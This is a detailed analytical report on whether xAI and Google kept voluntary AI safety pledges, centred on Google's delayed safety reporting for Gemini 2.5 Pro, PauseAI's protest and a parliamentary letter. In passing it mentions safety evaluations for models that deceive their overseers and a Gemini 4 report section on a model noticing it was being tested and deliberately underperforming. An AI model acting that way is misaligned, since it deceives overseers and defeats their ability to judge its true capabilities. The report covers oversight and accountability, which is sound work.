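The prospectus that followed in May described a wide range of legal and regulatory risks around Grok, according to Swift's MLex report, *SpaceX US securities filing reveals xAI details, insight into AI regulatory risks* (2026). Companies have to disclose such risks when they sell shares, so the letter may have had nothing to do with their inclusion. SpaceX listed on 12 June and raised $75 billion, the full amount it had reportedly been seeking. In a separate letter four days later, the shareholder group SOC Investment Group complained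 to the US securities regulator that the filing had omitted the departure of xAI's co-founders, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026).

xAI (2026) dropped the numerical limits from the framework it put into effect on 30 June. The company now uses much of the terminology of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and promises to proceed with a model only if it determines that the risks are "acceptable". Read alone, that promise is closer to commitment IV than anything in the earlier versions. But xAI refers to "risk tiers" without saying what they are, and no longer names the tests it uses. It may have private thresholds, and could argue that the Seoul text lets it withhold sensitive details.

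xAI has less of an excuse for how it made the change. It did not mention in the new framework that it had removed the limits, and it did not give the reasons that the commitments require for such a change. A week later Axios reported that xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh place in the Future of Life Institute's safety index, with a failing grade.

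## Google's late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released its AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and took 22 days to publish a model card. The delay led to a protest by PauseAI and a letter from British parliamentarians, although xAI had gone much longer without publishing a model card. In its defence, Google said that the model was only "experimental" and that the company had tested it before release.

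### From launch to full report

| Date in 2025 | Days since launch | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March | 0 | Google launches Gemini 2.5 Pro as an "experimental" model, without a model card |
| 29 March | 4 | Google opens it to all users of the Gemini app |
| 2 April | 8 | Google tells Fortune that it tested the model and that a report is "forthcoming" |
| 3 April | 9 | TechCrunch reports the "experimental" explanation |
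| 9 April | 15 | Fortune reports an "apparent violation" of Google's promises |
| 16 April | 22 | Google publishes the first model card |
| 28 April | 34 | Google publishes a fuller card that mentions outside testers |
| 9 May | 45 | Google updates the card to cover a newer version of the model |
| 17 June | 84 | Google publishes a technical report on the whole model family |

Kavukcuoglu (2025), the chief technology officer of Google DeepMind, announced the model in a blog post, *Gemini 2.5*, which gave the model's scores in maths, science and coding but no safety results. At first only developers and paying subscribers could use the model. Google then opened it to everyone with the Gemini app. "We want to get our most intelligent model into more people's hands asap", the company wrote in a post quoted by Android Authority (2025).

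Google gave journalists two explanations on consecutive days. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company had completed "internal development evaluations and assurance evaluations" before the release. TechCrunch then reported, after speaking to Google's head of product for Gemini, that the company had published no model card "because it considers the model to be an 'experimental' release". This quotation appears in PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, an account that includes dates for the events.

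On 9 April, Fortune accused Google of breaking its pledges by not publishing the model card. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, cited Google's July 2023 promises to the White House, the G7's October 2023 code of conduct, and the Seoul commitments. Fortune also asked whether UK AISI or its American counterpart had tested the model, but Google's spokesperson did not answer that question in the statement.

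### What Google published

The first card, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), contains a page of benchmark scores and a few safety results. In automated tests, for example, the share of its written answers that broke Google's content rules was 3.6 percentage points lower than for an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. Google wrote that the model's main safety limitations were refusing too many harmless requests and a tone that could sound "preachy". Google listed tests under its Frontier Safety Framework, which look for severe dangers such as help with biological weapons, but gave no results from them and did not mention outside testers.

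Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called this documentation "meager". He suspected that Google either "hadn't finished its safety testing" before the release or had finished but was now holding back results until a model reached all its users (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Google called any suggestion that it had reneged on its commitments "inaccurate" and said it would publish a fuller report when it released the final version.

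PauseAI dates the fuller card to 28 April. The 9 May version of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) has a long section on dangerous capabilities, in which Google marked its additions about the newer model as updates. The April version therefore probably already included the results for the March model. Those results cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, and models that deceive the people overseeing them.

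For each danger, Google defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra protections. The March model reached none of them. It did pass an early-warning threshold for helping people carry out major cyberattacks, and Google thought a new version might reach the critical level within months. On a new set of hacking challenges, the March model solved 11 of 28 medium ones and 4 of 12 hard ones.

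Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), covers the final version, which solved 6 of the 12 hard challenges and still reached no critical level. It also describes Google's outside testing for the first time in the affair, without naming the testers.

### Whether an "experimental" release is a deployment

The Seoul text does not define deployment, so Google could reasonably reserve the word for a finished product. The experimental version was also limited. Kavukcuoglu wrote that pricing and higher usage limits for "scaled production use" would come later, and Engadget's *Google’s new experimental AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, is now available* reported that non-subscribers got tighter limits than subscribers. A restricted release can help a company learn about a model's faults before businesses depend on it.

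The reply is that once everyone could use the model, Google had deployed it in any ordinary sense. The Gemini app had 400 million users by June, according to Google's technical report. Usage limits make some kinds of misuse harder, but a person seeking help with a weapon may need only a few good answers. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Fortune that nobody would accept rushing a car or a plane to market and checking its safety afterwards.

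Google's model cards also weaken the defence. Google ran the benchmarks in the first card on the experimental model from March, and explained in a footnote on 9 May that the model it had previously called "Preview" was "Experimental (03-25)". It had therefore published a card, under a new label and new terms of access, for the same model it had earlier considered too experimental to need one.

If an experimental release is not a deployment, a company could open such a model to the public without any risk assessment under commitment I. Google did not claim that it could skip the assessment. It said that it had tested the model first, and it used the experimental label only to explain the missing model card. According to Fortune (2025), the later letter from parliamentarians asked Google to define deployment as the point when a model becomes publicly accessible. That definition is better, but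 it was not in the text that Google signed.

### Commitment I and testing before release

PauseAI accuses Google of violating "the spirit of commitment I" by publishing its first safety report on Gemini 2.5 Pro late and leaving outside testing out of it. Neither complaint fits that commitment well. Commitment I is about assessing risks before deployment, while publication comes under commitment VII, which PauseAI does not cite. Under commitment I, companies are to consider results from "internal and external evaluations as appropriate". PauseAI's shortened quotation drops "internal and", which makes outside testing look more central to the commitment than it is.

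A more serious question is whether Google had tested the model for severe dangers by 25 March. The spokesperson mentioned development evaluations, which take place during and after training, and assurance evaluations, which staff outside the model's team carry out to inform the release decision. The spokesperson did not mention dangerous-capability tests, which are a separate category in Google's model cards.

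In the first card, Google did list those tests among evaluations "held prior to release". But the card was for the preview, so "release" may have meant April, not March. By 9 May Google had removed the words "prior to release" and added that its tests of the previous model, Gemini 2.0, "gave us confidence that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach" the critical levels. A company might write that if it had released the new model because of the old one's results and run the full tests afterwards. Google did not say it had done this, and the deletion may have been ordinary editing.

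Releasing the model in that order would be consistent with part of Google's method. Google sets its early-warning thresholds well below the critical levels. If a model stays under a warning threshold, Google assumes that any model it builds before the next round of tests will stay under the critical level. But the method also calls for new tests after an exceptional jump in capability, and at launch Kavukcuoglu had announced "a big leap over 2.0" in coding. When Google then tested the model, it crossed the warning threshold for cyberattacks.

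Commitment I does not prescribe a method of assessment, and even a forecast based on an older model is an assessment of a sort, so the evidence doesn't show that Google broke the commitment. Bankston's suspicion remains plausible, and Google could settle the matter by publishing its test dates.

The outside testing in the June report almost certainly came too late to affect the March release, because the testers used a version dated 6 May. Google may have used other outside testers earlier, since it mentioned some in April. Either way, the words "as appropriate" give Google wide discretion.

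### Commitment VII and a delay of weeks

Nolan and Kahn describe commitment VII as a promise of transparency about safety evaluations. Its wording is broader, covering the implementation of commitments I to VI, including a company's thresholds and internal governance. It does not require a report on each model, which makes it less helpful to Google's critics. Google could argue that a regular account of how it applies its framework would have kept the promise.

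Even a promise with no deadline must limit how long a company can wait, or the company could keep it just by intending to publish one day. A fair test is whether the company publishes the information while outsiders can still use it. Google's first model card passes that test, although it contained little. The dangerous-capability results passed more narrowly, since Google published them about five weeks after the launch and eight days before the date of the next version. A company that regularly published such results after replacing the model would be hard to call transparent.

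The commitment also did not allow for Google's reason for waiting, which was that the model was experimental. Its exception for sensitive information does not cover experimental models as such. Google did not invoke that exception, and it later published the results. However, Google did not strictly need an exception, because it was only postponing publication.

The preamble's promise of public reporting on models has no deadline either. Google reported the model's capabilities in detail on launch day but did not discuss its limitations until three weeks later. Critics were right to call the report late, but a delay of this length does not break commitment VII as written.

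### Commitment VIII and the unanswered question

PauseAI's most definite accusation concerns commitment VIII. It argues that Google "explicitly violated" this commitment by not stating whether governments took part in testing, even when reporters asked. Nolan and Kahn had written more cautiously that Google was "potentially in violation" because it had not answered.

The commitment requires a company to explain what part outsiders play, but not to explain it to any particular person. Google could have ignored Fortune's question and still kept the promise by publishing a paragraph on its website. The unanswered question matters only because no such paragraph about Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to have existed at the time.

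The first model card did not explain what role outside testers had played, or state that Google had used none. Google could not cite secrecy as a reason for the omission, because commitment VIII lacks the exception for sensitive information in commitment VII. In the fuller card, Google acknowledged "third party external testers" for weapons risks, but it reported only its own results and explained almost nothing about the testers' role.

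The June report gives a reasonable explanation of the model's outside testing. Google wrote that it had paid a few independent groups, including civil society and commercial organisations, to examine the 6 May version for several weeks. It chose them for their expertise in areas such as cyberattacks and weapons. They could turn down the model's safety filters but could not see its inner workings. Google acknowledged that they had not tested the final version. It did not name the groups, but commitment VIII does not require names.

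PauseAI's remaining complaint is that none of these documents states whether governments were involved. PauseAI again shortens the clause when quoting it. The original gives "governments, civil society, academics, and the public" as examples of external actors, and cutting the last three makes the clause read like a specific duty to report on governments. A company that describes civil society's role has given at least some of the explanation it promised.

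The omission still matters because Google had given earlier Gemini models to the British institute, so readers had good reason to wonder whether it had done so again. Google later disclosed something about the institute's access, but it could have done so in the first card. Google could argue that the clause concerns its general process, which it had outlined in an earlier report on Gemini 1.5, but that is a weak defence when a company uses outside testers on a new model and does not mention them. Google probably fell short of commitment VIII in April and mostly corrected this in June. That makes this the best of the Seoul charges, though the word "explicitly" is too strong.

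### The White House commitments of 2023

Google was one of seven companies that made voluntary promises to the Biden administration in July 2023. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) commits them to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". This promise supports the accusation much better than anything in the Seoul text because it requires a report for each major release.

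It also avoids the argument about deployment, since the duty depends on a "public release" and Kavukcuoglu had written that "our first 2.5 release is an experimental version". Google could argue that an experimental version wasn't "significant", but that would be awkward when it was advertising the model as its most intelligent.

The commitments apply only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text gives GPT-4 and other models of 2023 as examples, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly more capable than those. If the frontier instead moves as companies release better models, the comparison is closer. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat Gemini on one of the coding tests in Google's first model card. But Google had announced that its model led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", so it could hardly argue that the model was behind the frontier. OpenAI made that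 argument about GPT-4.1 in April 2025, when it declined to publish a safety report because the model was "not a frontier model".

Wang and colleagues found that when eight more companies signed in September 2023, the White House changed the scope to cover any model more powerful than the company's most advanced one. Gemini 2.5 Pro would qualify under that version too, since Google described it as its most advanced model for complex tasks.

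The White House text also specifies what a report should contain:

- the safety evaluations the company conducted, including those for dangerous capabilities where it is responsible to publish them
- significant limitations in the model's performance
- the model's effects on societal risks such as fairness and bias
- the results of adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave

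Google's first card covered limitations and some safety evaluations, but it had no dangerous-capability results, no discussion of bias and no results from adversarial testing. The fuller card added only the dangerous-capability results. Google reported on bias and adversarial testing in June. It found that automated attackers could make Gemini 2.5 Pro break its rules on dangerous content in 24.3% of cases, compared with 43.5% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. A critic could therefore say that Google took 84 days to publish everything it had promised, though it published its first card after 22.

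Google's plan to publish a detailed report "once per model family" is also hard to reconcile with a promise that covers all significant releases. A short card for each model could satisfy the promise, but only if it included the listed results.

However, the White House text has no deadline either. Its introduction comes close, since it describes a duty to make sure products are safe "before introducing them to the public" and includes publishing the results in that duty. This supports the view that a report should be ready at launch. But the sentence is not in the list of company commitments, so it does not prove that Google agreed to publish a report by then.

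The White House promises still applied after Biden left office. The companies had said they intended to keep them until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force, and the United States had no such federal regulations in April 2025. Bankston based his criticism on these promises and the G7 code, but PauseAI mentioned neither in its case against Google. It may have preferred the Seoul commitments because it was campaigning in Britain, where the government had helped to announce them and members of parliament could ask whether companies had kept them.

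## PauseAI's protest and the parliamentarians' letter to Google DeepMind

PauseAI organised a protest of about 60 people outside Google DeepMind's London offices on 30 June 2025, thirteen days after Google published its technical report on Gemini 2.5. The protesters objected to the model's late and incomplete safety reports. Two months later, PauseAI published an open letter in which British parliamentarians made the same accusation. There is no public sign that Google replied, but on the day the letter came out, Google disclosed who had tested the model, which it had not done in April.

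### The mock trial in King's Cross

PauseAI called the protest its biggest yet, though it had hoped for more people. Three days beforehand, Foot reported in the Islington Tribune, a local newspaper, that the group expected over 100 (*Tech firms urged to put the brakes on AI*). PauseAI's first protest in the area, in 2023, had consisted of two men, one of whom, Joseph Miller, was now the director of PauseAI UK.

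The protesters staged a mock trial outside Google's offices. Loubser quoted several of them in *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause*, and they talked mostly about extinction, unemployment and the lack of regulation. Louis Bergman, who had flown in from Philadelphia, wanted AI companies to face the sort of rules that govern meat packers and hairdressers. Tom Bibby, who handles PauseAI's communications, thought it incredibly likely that everyone would die if anyone built the technology. Ella Hughes, the organiser, said that Google needed "a big reminder that people are paying attention". Loubser summarised the accusation about Seoul, but none of the protesters quoted in the article mentioned a model card.

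The official demands were much drier. On its protest page, PauseAI called on Google DeepMind to do three things:

1. Define "deployment" so that a model counts as deployed once the public can use it.
2. Publish a specific timeline for releasing the safety reports on all its future models.
3. State for each model which government agencies and independent organisations are testing it, and exactly when.

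None of PauseAI's three requests is in the Seoul text, so it wasn't quite right for PauseAI to describe them as asking "just that Google honour the promises they've already made". PauseAI was asking Google to close the gaps in a loosely written pledge, which is reasonable to ask of a company that had just benefited from those gaps.

The request for a timeline was milder than it looks, because PauseAI did not ask for reports on the day of release. Google could have satisfied it by choosing a delay of a month or two and sticking to it. Naming the testers and giving dates would have been harder, because Google would have had to publish information that the British government treats as confidential. It would also have been the most useful of the three requests to meet, because dates would show whether anyone outside Google had examined a model before its public release.

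### Why a group that wants a moratorium asked for this

PauseAI wrote on the protest page that its "ultimate goal" was a moratorium on frontier AI development, and that what it needed "right now" was basic accountability. It conceded that today's models were not dangerous enough to cause mass destruction, but argued that if companies can ignore their promises while the risks are fairly low, there is little hope of holding them to anything once the risks are severe.

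PauseAI's *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises* gives a more strategic reason, arguing that holding Google accountable would preserve the legitimacy of the AI summits and "facilitate the passage of future AI regulation". On this view, the Seoul commitments are worth defending mainly because stronger rules might build on them.

PauseAI's demands were in some tension with Miller's call for regulation. Miller told TIME in August that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and that it was time for "real regulation". If Google had met all three demands, it could have cited this as evidence that voluntary commitments do work, at least under outside pressure. PauseAI presumably thought this unlikely, or thought the reports would be worth having anyway.

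Modest demands also made it easier to recruit politicians. PauseAI used the same three demands, word for word, in its August letter to Google, and the signatories included Conservatives and a former defence secretary. It's hard to imagine many of them signing a call to halt frontier AI.

### How PauseAI changed its account of the pledge

PauseAI at first misstated an important part of what Google had promised. In an early notice for the protest, it wrote that Google had pledged to test its models with outside evaluators before release. It used the same words in the first version of its web page (PauseAI, 2025), and later rewrote both the page and the notice.

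| | Early wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| What Google pledged at Seoul | To test models "with independent third-party evaluators before release" | To test models, and to "consider results from independent third-party evaluators as appropriate" |
| The White House and G7 promises | Google "appears to have violated all three sets of safety commitments", counting Seoul | Google appears to have violated these two as well, "at least in spirit" |
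| What PauseAI wanted | "Conduct proper external testing before releasing AI models" and publish the results | "Publish timely and transparent reports" on the testing Google does before deployment |

The early wording presented something Google "should consider" as a requirement. If Google had pledged to use outside testers before every release, it would have had almost no defense against the accusation. The later wording is close to the text of commitment I. PauseAI also removed the call for external testing from its summary of demands, as it could no longer present this as an existing promise.

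The group was right to make this correction. It did not mark the change on either page, though its website's edit history is public. Watchdogs had criticised OpenAI and xAI for altering safety documents without saying so, and campaigners who rely on the exact words of a pledge would do well to meet the same standard.

The correction came after Foot's preview had reported the group's claim that Google and others had agreed to let independent bodies test models before release. The later page also still contains mistakes. It says Google promised "full transparency", without mentioning the exceptions, and dates Google's signature of the G7 code to 2025, although the code dates from October 2023. PauseAI also kept the phrase "No external evaluation" in its description of the launch, although it knew only that Google had not reported any.

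PauseAI retreated to saying that Google broke its White House promises "in spirit", while continuing to accuse it of explicitly breaching commitment VIII of the Seoul text. PauseAI's August letter to Google did not mention the White House promises. This softer line is odd, since those promises support PauseAI's complaint better than the Seoul text does.

### Who signed the letter

On 29 August 2025, PauseAI published the letter to Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind. Its volunteers had emailed their members of parliament to ask them to sign. TIME, which saw the letter before publication, counted 60 signatories. PauseAI's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025) now lists 63, so three more probably signed afterwards.

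Of the 63 parliamentarians who signed the letter, 14 are MPs, about 2% of the House of Commons, so headlines about "lawmakers" could give an exaggerated impression of dissent there. Another 22 sit in the House of Lords, including two bishops, and 27 belong to the devolved legislatures, with ten each in Scotland and Northern Ireland and seven in Wales. The MPs include all four Greens and all four members of Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, who were elected in 2024. Three are from Labour, which had a large majority and was the only party able to pass a law on AI.

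The letter is more impressive for who signed it than for how many did. Signatories include Lord Browne of Ladyton, the former defence secretary; Baroness Kidron, who is well known for her campaigns on children's rights online; Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland; and George Freeman, a Conservative MP and former science minister. PauseAI counts more than ten parties among the signatories, and the range seems genuine.

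Several signatories added their own statements. Kidron wrote that voluntary promises "only work if they're transparent", and that people needed to know the timeline of the testing and who had done it. Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative MP, said that Google must "come clean". Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, asked TIME how much of Google's huge investment in AI was going into public safety and how much into computing power.

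### What the letter argued

The signatories accused Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public", based mainly on commitment VIII. They complained that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report, published a minimal model card a month later, and refused to tell journalists whether government bodies such as UK AISI had taken part in testing. They argued that calling the model "experimental" did not excuse Google, because a system that anyone on the internet can use has been "deployed in every meaningful sense".

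To show what was at stake, the parliamentarians noted that Hassabis himself had said artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in all areas, might arrive within five years. They also noted that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most prominent researchers, put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more. They asked why anyone else would take the safety standards seriously if the companies that helped write them treated them as optional.

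PauseAI quoted the commitments more carefully this time. The letter includes the words "as appropriate" and "if at all", which weaken its case, but it still shortens the list of external actors in commitment VIII to "governments".

A bigger problem is that the letter's facts were out of date. Its account of what Google published ends with the model card, "lacking any substantive detail about external evaluations". By 29 August, Google's technical report, which described outside testing, had been public for more than two months. The signatories could fairly have criticised the report for being late and not naming the testers, but a parliamentarian who relied on the letter alone would not have known the report existed.

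The complaint about government testing was sounder. Google still had not said whether UK AISI had tested the model, five months after the launch and more than four months after Fortune asked.

### What Google told journalists

Google responded to the protest with a two-sentence statement to the Islington Tribune, saying that it was committed to developing AI safely and would "continue to evolve our model testing and reporting" as the technology changed. The statement did not mention the Seoul commitments, Gemini 2.5 Pro or UK AISI. Foot printed it three days before the protest, and Loubser's article carried the same words afterwards. Google had therefore written the statement in response to a planned protest, and evidently saw no reason to add to it after the protest took place.

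The statement to TIME in August was more specific. "We're fulfilling our public commitments, including the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments", a spokesperson wrote, adding that Google's models underwent safety checks "including by UK AISI and other third-party testers" and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception". Fortune received much the same statement (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

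The spokesperson also answered the question Google had left open in April, saying that the company had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with UK AISI and with outside experts including Dreadnode, Vaultis and Apollo Research, which is known for testing whether models deceive people. But UK AISI had received the model only after its release on 25 March.

The public had the model before UK AISI did, but Google described the institute's checks as "part of our development process", which most readers would take to mean that the institute had examined the model before its release.

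Google could defend the phrase. It regarded the March version as experimental and continued to develop the model until the final version in June, so the institute may well have tested the model before what Google considered the real launch. This defence depends on when the institute received the model, which TIME does not report, and on what Google counts as deployment, which PauseAI wanted it to change.

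### What the disclosure does to the charges

The admission about UK AISI does not prove a breach of commitment I, which did not require Google to give the institute the model at all.

When PauseAI first accused Google of breaking the spirit of the commitment, it had little evidence beyond a late model card. The accusation became much stronger once Google confirmed that the world's best-known government testing body, which exists largely to examine models before release, had not seen this one in time. Google had done better in April 2024, when Google DeepMind was the only company reported to have let the institute test an unreleased model.

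A defender of the letter went further and argued that if Google had not given the institute early access, it had almost certainly not given it to any other outsider. That may be true, since the outside testers in Google's technical report used a version from May and there is no evidence of any external test before 25 March. But the inference is weaker than it sounds, because a company can hire a private tester under a confidentiality agreement much more easily than it can arrange access for a foreign government. Google named Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis but did not give their start dates, which would have resolved the matter.

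The effect on commitment VIII is nearly the reverse. PauseAI had accused Google of not stating whether governments were involved in testing, and Google had now stated this. It also named three other testers, which went further than the commitment requires. By the evening of 29 August, the accusation no longer described what Google was doing, though it was still a fair description of what it had done in April.

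However, Google had not put any of this in the model card or the technical report, and had instead told a reporter who asked. Commitment VIII does not specify where a company must give its explanation, and a quotation in TIME reaches more people than a technical report, but someone who wants to know how Google tests its models shouldn't have to find an old magazine article. Google did name the three organisations on its own website in December 2025, in a post about its testing in general. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) lists them among the experts who test Google's models, and says the company has worked with the institute "since its inception in November 2023 to test our most capable models". The post does not mention the letter or the order of events in March.

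The disclosure may also explain Google's initial silence. If the institute had not yet received the model when Fortune asked about it in early April, a truthful answer would have been awkward for Google. This is a guess that fits the dates, but Google may instead have had a policy of not discussing government testing.

On the day the letter was published, Google partly met one of the three demands by naming testers for a single model, but it did not define deployment or commit to a timeline.

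### Why Google and not xAI

Some of the sharpest criticism of the letter came from Zach Stein-Perlman, the AI Lab Watch researcher who had caught xAI exceeding its own limit on dishonesty. He wanted more safety reporting, but he was uncomfortable with both the letter's accusation and what it asked for.

One of his objections was that Google was the wrong target. He thought it was at worst the third-best company at publishing its safety test results, and that Meta and xAI were far worse. He was also not convinced that Google had broken a promise, since neither the Seoul text nor the White House text requires a report to be ready on the day of release. But he said it might have broken commitment I, depending on how one reads the duty to assess risks.

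He also objected to the pledges themselves. He believed that most of the danger comes from internal deployment, which is a company's own use of a model, often before anyone outside has heard of it. If so, a report timed to the public launch may come months after the company began relying on the model, and the campaign would have focused on a date that matters little for safety.

Defenders of the letter argued that people understand a promise to report publicly as a promise to report in time to be useful, and that a company that means something else should say so. Their main complaint was that the late report suggested Google had broken its promise to test the model thoroughly before release. They added that Google could not be held to a promise about internal deployment because it had made none publicly. Stein-Perlman came to think that, on balance, Google had not fully complied with the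 Seoul commitments over Gemini 2.5, but added that perhaps he just didn't care much about those particular commitments.

Miller told TIME that PauseAI was also concerned about other companies and had picked Google because it was close by. DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and no other frontier developer is based in Britain, so British politicians had a reason to take an interest. Another argument for choosing Google DeepMind was that it had a fairly good reputation for safety, while Meta and xAI already had poor ones, and that most people did not know it had done anything wrong.

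This second argument makes sense as a theory of naming and shaming, but it is a little uncomfortable because it means protesting against the better-behaved company. Stein-Perlman's ranking looks right. By August 2025, six of the original sixteen signatories still had no published safety framework, and xAI had just released its first model card. The letter's description of Google as "among the first to abandon" the standards was therefore misleading.

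The news reports compared Google with other developers. TIME noted that OpenAI had also taken 22 days to publish a safety report for its Deep Research tool in February, the same time Google took with its first model card. TIME also said that xAI had yet to publish a report for Grok 4, although xAI had done so nine days earlier. Nolan compared Google's first card with the one for Meta's Llama 4, which was about as brief. These comparisons suggest that similar complaints could have been made about other developers, though they don't bear on whether Google kept its own promise.

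One participant in the debate preferred a deadline of a month after release, fearing that requiring same-day reports would lead companies to rush their tests and safety staff to neglect more important work. PauseAI's request for a timeline was compatible with such a deadline. Google's first model card would have met it easily, but the fuller one, which included the results on dangerous capabilities, would have missed it by a few days.

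### The search for a formal answer

The letter ended with a request to Hassabis for a response and "concrete actions". As of December 2026, neither Google nor PauseAI appears to have published a reply from him. He may have replied privately, but PauseAI would have had good reason to publicise a reply or complain about a bad one.

The government came closest to an official verdict on Google before the letter, when it answered two written questions in Parliament. The first, asked on 24 June 2025, was whether the technology secretary would hold discussions with Google about its compliance with the Seoul commitments, according to Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025). The second, asked two days after the protest, was what assessment he had made of Google's compliance over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Parallel Parliament records that the minister Feryal Clark gave both the same answer, in which she repeated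 the government's general line on the Seoul signatories and welcomed Google's recent framework for its attention to models that deceive people.

Clark responded to a question about whether Google had kept a promise by praising a different document. She did not say whether Google had complied, though the government was in a good position to know, since the institute could have told ministers when it received the model.

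The letter's signatories later had several chances to raise it in person. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP and signatory, opened a debate on AI safety on 10 December 2025. He thanked Miller and another PauseAI member for their help and urged colleagues to read the group's briefing (Parallel Parliament, 2025). He complained that UK AISI "currently relies on companies' good will" and called for an AI bill, but did not mention the letter or Google's record on Gemini. Ben Lake, another signatory, used his three minutes to propose an international ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it can be done safely.

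Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP who had not signed the letter, came closest to the subject that afternoon. She said she had asked parliamentary questions about transparency and did not completely agree with the government that AI companies were complying with international agreements. She wanted a law requiring companies to evaluate frontier models in advance.

The letter's signatories had a better opportunity to question Google in January 2026, when its global head of human rights, Alexandria Walden, gave evidence to a parliamentary committee. Two of the members present, Swayne and Baroness Kennedy, had signed the letter, which publicly accused Google of a breach of trust. The transcript, published as the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), contains no question about the letter or the Seoul commitments. Votes in the Commons kept interrupting the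 session, which left members little time, and Walden's job is human rights, not model testing. Even so, Swayne had time to ask whether people should be told when a service uses AI, and Kennedy had time to ask who is liable when a chatbot invents facts. Walden brought up model cards herself while describing Google as "traditionally" a leader on transparency, but nobody asked her about the one that had arrived three weeks late.

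A month later the same committee questioned the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Baroness Chakrabarti, another signatory, asked him which regulators could block an AI system before its release, and suggested that Britain had no real system for approving AI in advance like the one it has for medicines. According to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026), Narayan replied that regulators mostly check compliance after release, and that the government had built UK AISI so that it could also assess models beforehand. Neither he nor Chakrabarti mentioned that the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after its release.

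## Google's safety reporting on later models

Since August 2025, Google has usually published a model card by the day the public could use a new model, whereas the card for Gemini 2.5 Pro took 22 days. PauseAI had asked Google to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, to commit to a timeline for safety reports, and to say who tests each model and when. Google now mostly acts in line with the first request. It has named some testers without giving dates, and there is no sign that it has committed to a timeline.

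### The record from August 2025 to December 2026

"Not established" in the table means that the available evidence doesn't settle the point, not that Google failed to test the model or to publish something.

| Model | First access | Model card or safety report | Outside testers and governments named | When they tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 1 August 2025, for subscribers | Card on 1 August 2025 | Not established | Not established |
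| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | Card on 18 November 2025; separate safety report the same month | UK AISI, Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis | UK AISI had "early access"; dates not established |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026, or 12 February if the updated Deep Think ran on it | Card with the release | Not established | Not established |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 for approved security partners; 13 October for the public | Card by 13 October 2026; long safety report the same month | Report covers outside testing; names not established | Not established |
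| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October 2026, for selected security partners | No card by 5 November 2026; later position not established | Not established | Not established |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November 2026 | Not established | Not established | Not established |

Deep Think is a reasoning mode that uses more computing time on hard problems. Google gave the 2.5 version its own card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), dated 1 August. Google was therefore already publishing promptly four weeks before the parliamentarians accused it of a breach of trust over the earlier model.

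Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) appeared online a few hours before the model's release, and someone saved a copy before Google took it down. Google DeepMind wrote in the card that it contained "more essential information" than earlier ones, mentioning the training data and the model's intended uses. It published the results on severe dangers separately, in the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025). According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, Google acknowledged risky capabilities in areas such as cybersecurity and said it had added protections.

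Google stopped publishing a separate report for every model. In late July 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier safety* web page directed readers to its safety reports for "the full results from our evaluations", but listed only the report for Gemini 3 Pro. Gemini 3.1 Pro had come out five months earlier with a model card.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is far more extensive than anything Google published about Gemini 2.5 Pro. It runs to more than 90 pages, with separate sections on outside testing for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and manipulation, and another on whether the model noticed it was being tested and deliberately underperformed.

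Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, covered the release of Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026. It is unclear what safety information Google published with that model.

### Who tested Gemini 3, and when

Google came closest to meeting PauseAI's third request with Gemini 3. The company wrote in its February 2026 *Progress Report* that it had given UK AISI and similar bodies "early access" to the model, and that Apollo Research, Vaultis, Dreadnode and others had assessed it.

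The early access matters more than the names, because the institute had received Gemini 2.5 Pro only after the public did. But the report does not give the exact dates PauseAI had asked for, so the institute could have received the new model two days or two months before its release. The outside testers in Google's June 2025 report had several weeks with the model, and a tester with much less time could probably do little more than a quick check.

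Google also seems to have left the names of the testing institutions out of its safety documents. A contributor to a discussion of the Gemini 3 reports on thezvi, the newsletter of the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, could not understand why. The contributor argued that named testers could at least confirm the basic facts on the day of release and say that they weren't alarmed, even if their full findings took longer. Checking a company's claims this way would take little effort and would not require Google to publish anything sensitive.

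### The Deep Think update of February 2026

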